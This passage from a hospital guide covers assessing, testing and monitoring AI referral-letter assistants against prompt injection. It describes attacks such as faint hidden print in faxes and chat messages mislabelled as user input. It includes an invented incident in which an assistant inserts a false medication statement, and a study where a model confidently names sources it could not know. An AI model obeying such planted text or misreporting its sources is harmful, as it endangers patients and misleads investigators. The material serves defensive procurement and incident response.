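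| Defer | A document is missing, and the vendor has given a date for it |
| Reject | A severe harm exceeds its limit with no other control to catch it, or the vendor of a high-impact product supplies no adequate test and permits none |

A pilot can't replace the missing evidence. If 20 of the 200,000 letters a year are malicious, a three-month pilot on a tenth of the letters would receive an average of 0.5 malicious letters. Three months without an incident would provide almost no evidence about injection, although the pilot could provide a great deal about false alarms and how carefully nurses read.

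Deferring the decision is often fairer than rejecting the product, since some vendors have never been asked for this evidence. A vendor that replies "we have not tested this, and can do so by December" is more helpful than one that sends a certificate for something else. The deferral needs a deadline, and the product should stay disconnected from real charts until then.

The person who accepts the remaining risk should understand how it could affect a patient. In the guide's table of responsibilities, the chief information security officer is accountable for the vendor assessment and the chief information officer for go-live, while clinical leaders are only consulted. The approval form has a line for a clinical owner to sign "if applicable". The hospital should require that signature for any product that summarises or proposes care.

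For the referral assistant, the hospital checks the second attestation and then tests its own nurses. They record the allergy in 59 of 60 test letters, the same number as nurses working without the assistant. The hospital approves build 4.3 with conditions:

- Nurses enter allergies from the letter itself, and handwritten letters and letters in other languages go straight to a nurse.
- The assistant starts with hearing and orthopaedic referrals. Suspected cancer and heart disease stay outside it, because a wrong urgency there could cost a life.
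- Clinicians may use the proposed orders, since the two working attack designs are within the agreed limit, but each clinician first learns what those attacks do.
- The approval ends when the attestation expires.

If the vendor had sent only the first attestation and refused to allow a test, the hospital would have had to reject the product, however well it summarised ordinary letters.

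## Keeping the evidence valid after the product goes live

The hospital's approval of build 4.3 ends on 31 March 2027 at the latest, but the test results behind it could be out of date long before then. The testers tried one configuration against the attacks they knew about in September, and both the configuration and the known attacks will change.

### Why a test result expires

The biggest change is usually a new model from the supplier. Newer models often resist injection better, but not always. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. Opus 5 reversed this, cutting an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%, according to figures Schneier quotes. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks through connectors dropped from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to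 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Bigger models aren't always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

The vendor can also make a product more vulnerable to injection without changing the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 5,200 test runs on web pages containing injections. Models were markedly more likely to follow the injected text when software had converted the page to plain text. An update to the software that converts faxes and PDFs could have a similar effect. The risk from a new data source depends largely on how its text enters the prompt. *LivePI* (2026) describes an agent whose software labelled group-chat messages as coming from the user, and injections in the chat succeeded against every model tested.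 A vendor that connected portal messages to the referral assistant could make the same mistake.

Attackers continue to publish new methods after a product goes live. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A published attack on a leading model is therefore worth testing on a hospital's product, even if the product uses a different model.

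The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that major updates often reset customers' settings to the vendor's defaults, and it calls checking them after every update "non-negotiable". For the referral assistant, a reset could loosen the detector's threshold or let the viewer load images again. The hospital also needs a plan for the hours between the update and when the settings are corrected.

| What changes | What to check again |
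|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The whole regression set (described below), then new attacks by testers who can revise them |
| The vendor edits the system prompt or template | The whole regression set, and the role under which the letter appears in the complete prompt |
| The vendor changes a filter, a threshold or the text conversion | Attack letters by fax, email and upload, including hidden and faint text, and clean letters for false alarms |
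| The vendor adds a tool or widens a permission | The product map, the impact level, the list of refused actions, and new attacks aimed at the tool |
| The vendor connects a new data source | The product map, and attacks planted in that source |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Several versions of it, rewritten as referral letters |
| The vendor releases any other update | Every setting in Annex A, the refused actions and the regression set |
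| The hospital adds a specialty or cuts nursing time | How many known errors nurses catch in test drafts |
| Nobody announces a change | The regression set once a month, in case the supplier has changed the model without notice |

### A regression set for every update

A regression set is a fixed collection of tests that engineers rerun after each change to check whether anything has got worse. For the referral assistant, it could contain the 90 attack designs from the September test, a copy of each letter without the planted text, 300 ordinary letters, and direct requests for forbidden actions such as opening a second chart. Software can score most of the results overnight because the assistant picks the urgency, specialty and test codes from fixed lists. Clinicians only need to read a sample of the free-text reasons for referral. The tests need to be quick because the council's suggested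 minimum notice is 30 days for ordinary updates but only 72 hours for urgent security patches.

The hospital and vendor should agree in advance on which test results stop an update. One successful request for a second chart should stop it, and so should one attack design that lowers the urgency when it didn't before. Small changes in a count that was already above zero are harder to interpret. If attacks produced an unrequested test in 6 of 300 letters before the update and 12 of 300 after, the difference could easily be chance, so the engineers should resend those designs many more times before blaming the update.

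Old attacks can't show how the product would handle new ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents, mostly with injections that one such agent had encountered on live websites. Replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised them after each failure, the success rate averaged 78.8% across the agents, with a high of 95.4%, though the program used feedback that the sender of a fax would not get. A good regression result is therefore a reason to install an update but not to renew the attestation, which requires testing with new attacks written by people who can adapt them.

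The hospital can withhold some of the letters from the vendor and replace them at each renewal to stop the vendor from tuning the product to the set.

### Logging enough to reconstruct an incident

If the assistant follows a planted instruction, the hospital has to use its logs to work out what happened. For each letter, it should be able to retrieve the following.

| What to log | What it helps an investigator find out |
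|---|---|
| The original document, its route, sender and arrival time | Where the text came from, and what a person could see on the page |
| The text that the software extracted | Whether the model read words that the nurse couldn't see |
| The chart entries retrieved, with their versions | What the chart contained at the time, since staff may have changed it |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and filters | Which other letters met the same weakness |
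| Each filter's score, threshold and decision | Whether the filter missed the text or never ran |
| Every tool call, including refused ones | What the assistant tried to do |
| The model's output and the draft on screen | Whether the model or the surrounding software caused the error |
| The nurse's edits and approval | Which words a person added or accepted |

The log also has to keep the links between these items. Agents often cite a source by a short label such as "in-3", so the log must record which document had that label. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two language models the records of a simulated banking agent and asked which documents the agent had cited for a value, such as an account number. In 28 cases the answer depended on a table of labels that the researchers had withheld. One model, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of these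 cases. It was right in 22, so most of its guesses looked like genuine findings. A hospital that trusted a wrong guess might accuse the wrong clinic.

A log can look complete and still have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records kept by harnesses, the programs that run agents and carry out their tool calls. One popular harness, SWE-agent, rejected any reply in which the model requested several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

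Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness. In one test, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Most hospitals already have such second logs. The EHR records each chart the assistant's account opens, and the fax server records each incoming fax. If the vendor's log shows 60 chart lookups on a day when the EHR shows 61, someone has to explain the additional lookup in the EHR.

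This logging copies a great deal of PHI into a system that clinicians rarely look at. The hospital can store a reference to the original fax instead of a duplicate, if nobody can alter or delete the original. It should let only a few named people open the full prompts, and should record each time they do. It can delete the prompts sooner than the versions, times and filter decisions, but not too soon, because an injection may go unnoticed for weeks.

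If the vendor or its model supplier holds any of these records, the business associate agreement has to cover them. Under the council's Phase 6, on ending a contract, the data that a hospital must sort for export, archiving or destruction includes prompts, logs, histories of staff overrides and the vendor's backups.

### Records that prove a control ran

Some vendors sell a tamper-evident log as an attestation. One is GLACIS, a start-up that, according to GeekWire, treats healthcare as its entry point. According to GLACIS's *What is AI Attestation?*, whenever a control such as an injection detector runs, the software records the control's name, settings and result, along with the time and a hash of the input. It signs the record and includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who later alters or removes a record breaks the chain.

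This is useful evidence that a control was switched on. If a vendor relaxed the detector's threshold after the sale, the settings in the records should no longer match Annex A. But the hash chain only protects the records as the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues made a harness keep false records, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and adding a made-up sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness had calculated it from the false records.

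Special hardware can give stronger proof. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and its filter in a sealed area of a cloud server. The cloud provider's system then signed a statement of which program had run, along with a hash of the input and response. A user could check the signed statement without seeing the vendor's system prompt. The check detected every simulated tampering attempt, and the sealed area slowed the agent by about a third.

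One of the filters in that experiment caught only 54% of unsafe messages. The system would have issued a valid proof for each message the filter missed, because the filter had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the proof as proof of safety.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft specification for signed records, sets out similar limits. A valid signature does not show whether the decision was right, whether the issuer recorded every decision, when it signed the record, or which model ran. Chueayen also cautions that a hash can be personal data. If the text is short or predictable, someone can hash likely versions until one matches. According to GLACIS's *For Healthcare Organizations*, the company's product sends hashes out of the hospital but never the clinical text. This is much safer than sending the text, but the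 hashes may still be personal data.

A hospital should ask who besides the vendor holds a copy of the records. According to the package page for GLACIS's software in May 2026, its outside witnessing service was not yet available and the software signed records locally. That may have changed since. *AI Vendor Due Diligence Checklist* (Shannon, 2026), written on behalf of GLACIS, lists ten questions. Some are good, such as whether a vendor can reconstruct everything the model read before a given output, but none covers how often an injection gets past the controls.

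### An injected sentence in later notes

In Phase 4 of the council's guide, hospitals watch for warning signs such as attempted injections, unusual behaviour and changes in how often staff override the product. Phase 5 covers the response to an incident, which the following invented case illustrates using the referral assistant.

A pharmacist is preparing a patient for knee surgery in two days. The clinic note says the patient has stopped taking blood thinners, but the pharmacy is still supplying them. The surgeon copied that statement from the AI assistant's summary of a referral letter that arrived five weeks earlier. The letter on screen does not say this. The log shows that the software also extracted a line of very faint print, which was an instruction to include the statement in the summary.

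The pharmacist first calls the surgical team, because operating without stopping the medicine could cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital then restricts the assistant. The council recommends escalating steps, starting with limiting the rate of use, then restricting inputs and outputs, then removing capabilities, and finally shutting the system down. Blocking the sender would be the mildest response here, but any letter could contain faint print, so the hospital stops all summaries. Under a plan made before go-live, the nurses go back to reading 60 letters a day, which takes about five hours at five minutes each.

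Next, an engineer disconnects the tools by revoking the account's rights to open charts, save summaries and propose orders. Logging continues. The hospital also stops its other AI products from reading this patient's chart, because they might repeat the false sentence.

The hospital tells the vendor at once, but asks it not to repair anything until both have preserved the evidence. They copy the original fax, the extracted text, the complete prompt, the output, the filter's decision, the nurse's approval and the EHR's access log, and they suspend automatic deletion. These files still contain the injection, which could also affect any language model used to analyse them.

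To find the affected charts, engineers first reread all 2,400 letters since go-live for other attacks, comparing the extracted text with what a person could see. They find the faint line in three letters from the same fax number, and the assistant had followed it in two. They then look for later notes that repeated the two false summaries. They find four by searching for the exact words, and use the EHR's access log to find a fifth, in which another AI product had reworded the sentence as "not anticoagulated".

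Clinicians correct all seven documents with dated amendments that leave the original wording in the chart's history, and they review every decision based on those documents. Engineers remove the false text from any stored summary or search index that an AI product can read, because it could otherwise reappear, as the false dose did in Doctronic's later chats. The engineers then check each product by having it summarise the corrected charts.

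The hospital notifies both patients and any outside clinicians who received the notes. It also calls the clinic whose number appeared on the faxes, because an attacker may have faked the number or broken into the clinic's systems. The vendor has to warn its other customers. The hospital's lawyers should join on the first day, because they decide which regulators need a report and some deadlines are short.

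Phase 5 includes returning to an earlier version of the model, but that only helps if an update caused the problem. Here the older builds read faint print too, so the vendor instead changes the text conversion to flag print that a person couldn't see. That changes Annex A, so the attestation expires and the product needs a new test. Several variations of the attack go into the regression set. The hospital restores drafting first and lets the assistant save to charts only after some weeks of closer monitoring.

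### How outsiders report flaws

An outside researcher might have found the faint-print weakness first, and would then have needed a contact at the vendor to report it to. Mindgard sent its reports to Doctronic through a support desk, where automated messages closed the request. A published disclosure policy prevents this by naming a contact and stating what each side can expect.

Heidi Health (2026) dated the first version of its policy March 2026, a month after telling Mindgard that it did not engage with unsolicited reports. The table compares the policy's terms with what a hospital should want from any vendor.

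| Subject | Heidi's terms | What a hospital should want |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In scope, including planted text that persists in stored or retrieved data | An explicit mention, because a general policy may cover only conventional flaws |
| Permitted tests | Manual tests in the researcher's own account, with no high-volume prompting | The same, plus a test copy for larger experiments |
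| First response | A target of five business days; after that, the researcher may publish with five more days' notice | A deadline with a consequence |
| Time to repair | Up to 90 days, unless both sides agree to more | Less time for flaws that could injure a patient |
| Legal protection | No legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules | The same |
| Payment | No regular bounty, but occasional discretionary payments | Optional |
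| Warning customers | No commitment | A duty to warn, in the contract |

Heidi's terms on injection are clear and generous, and the company asks researchers to describe the possible clinical harm. But its rules on testing production systems conflict. The policy excludes any such testing without written permission, while the accompanying guidelines allow manual tests in the researcher's own account. The severity examples are all conventional security problems, such as access to another user's records, so a researcher can't tell how Heidi would rate an injection that put a false statement in a clinical note.

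The most important gap for a hospital is that the vendor has no duty to warn it about flaws. The vendor and a researcher could know about a flaw for up to 90 days while the nurses who rely on the product do not. The contract can require the vendor to tell affected hospitals within a day of confirming any flaw that could alter a draft, and to advise them which feature to switch off until a fix is ready.
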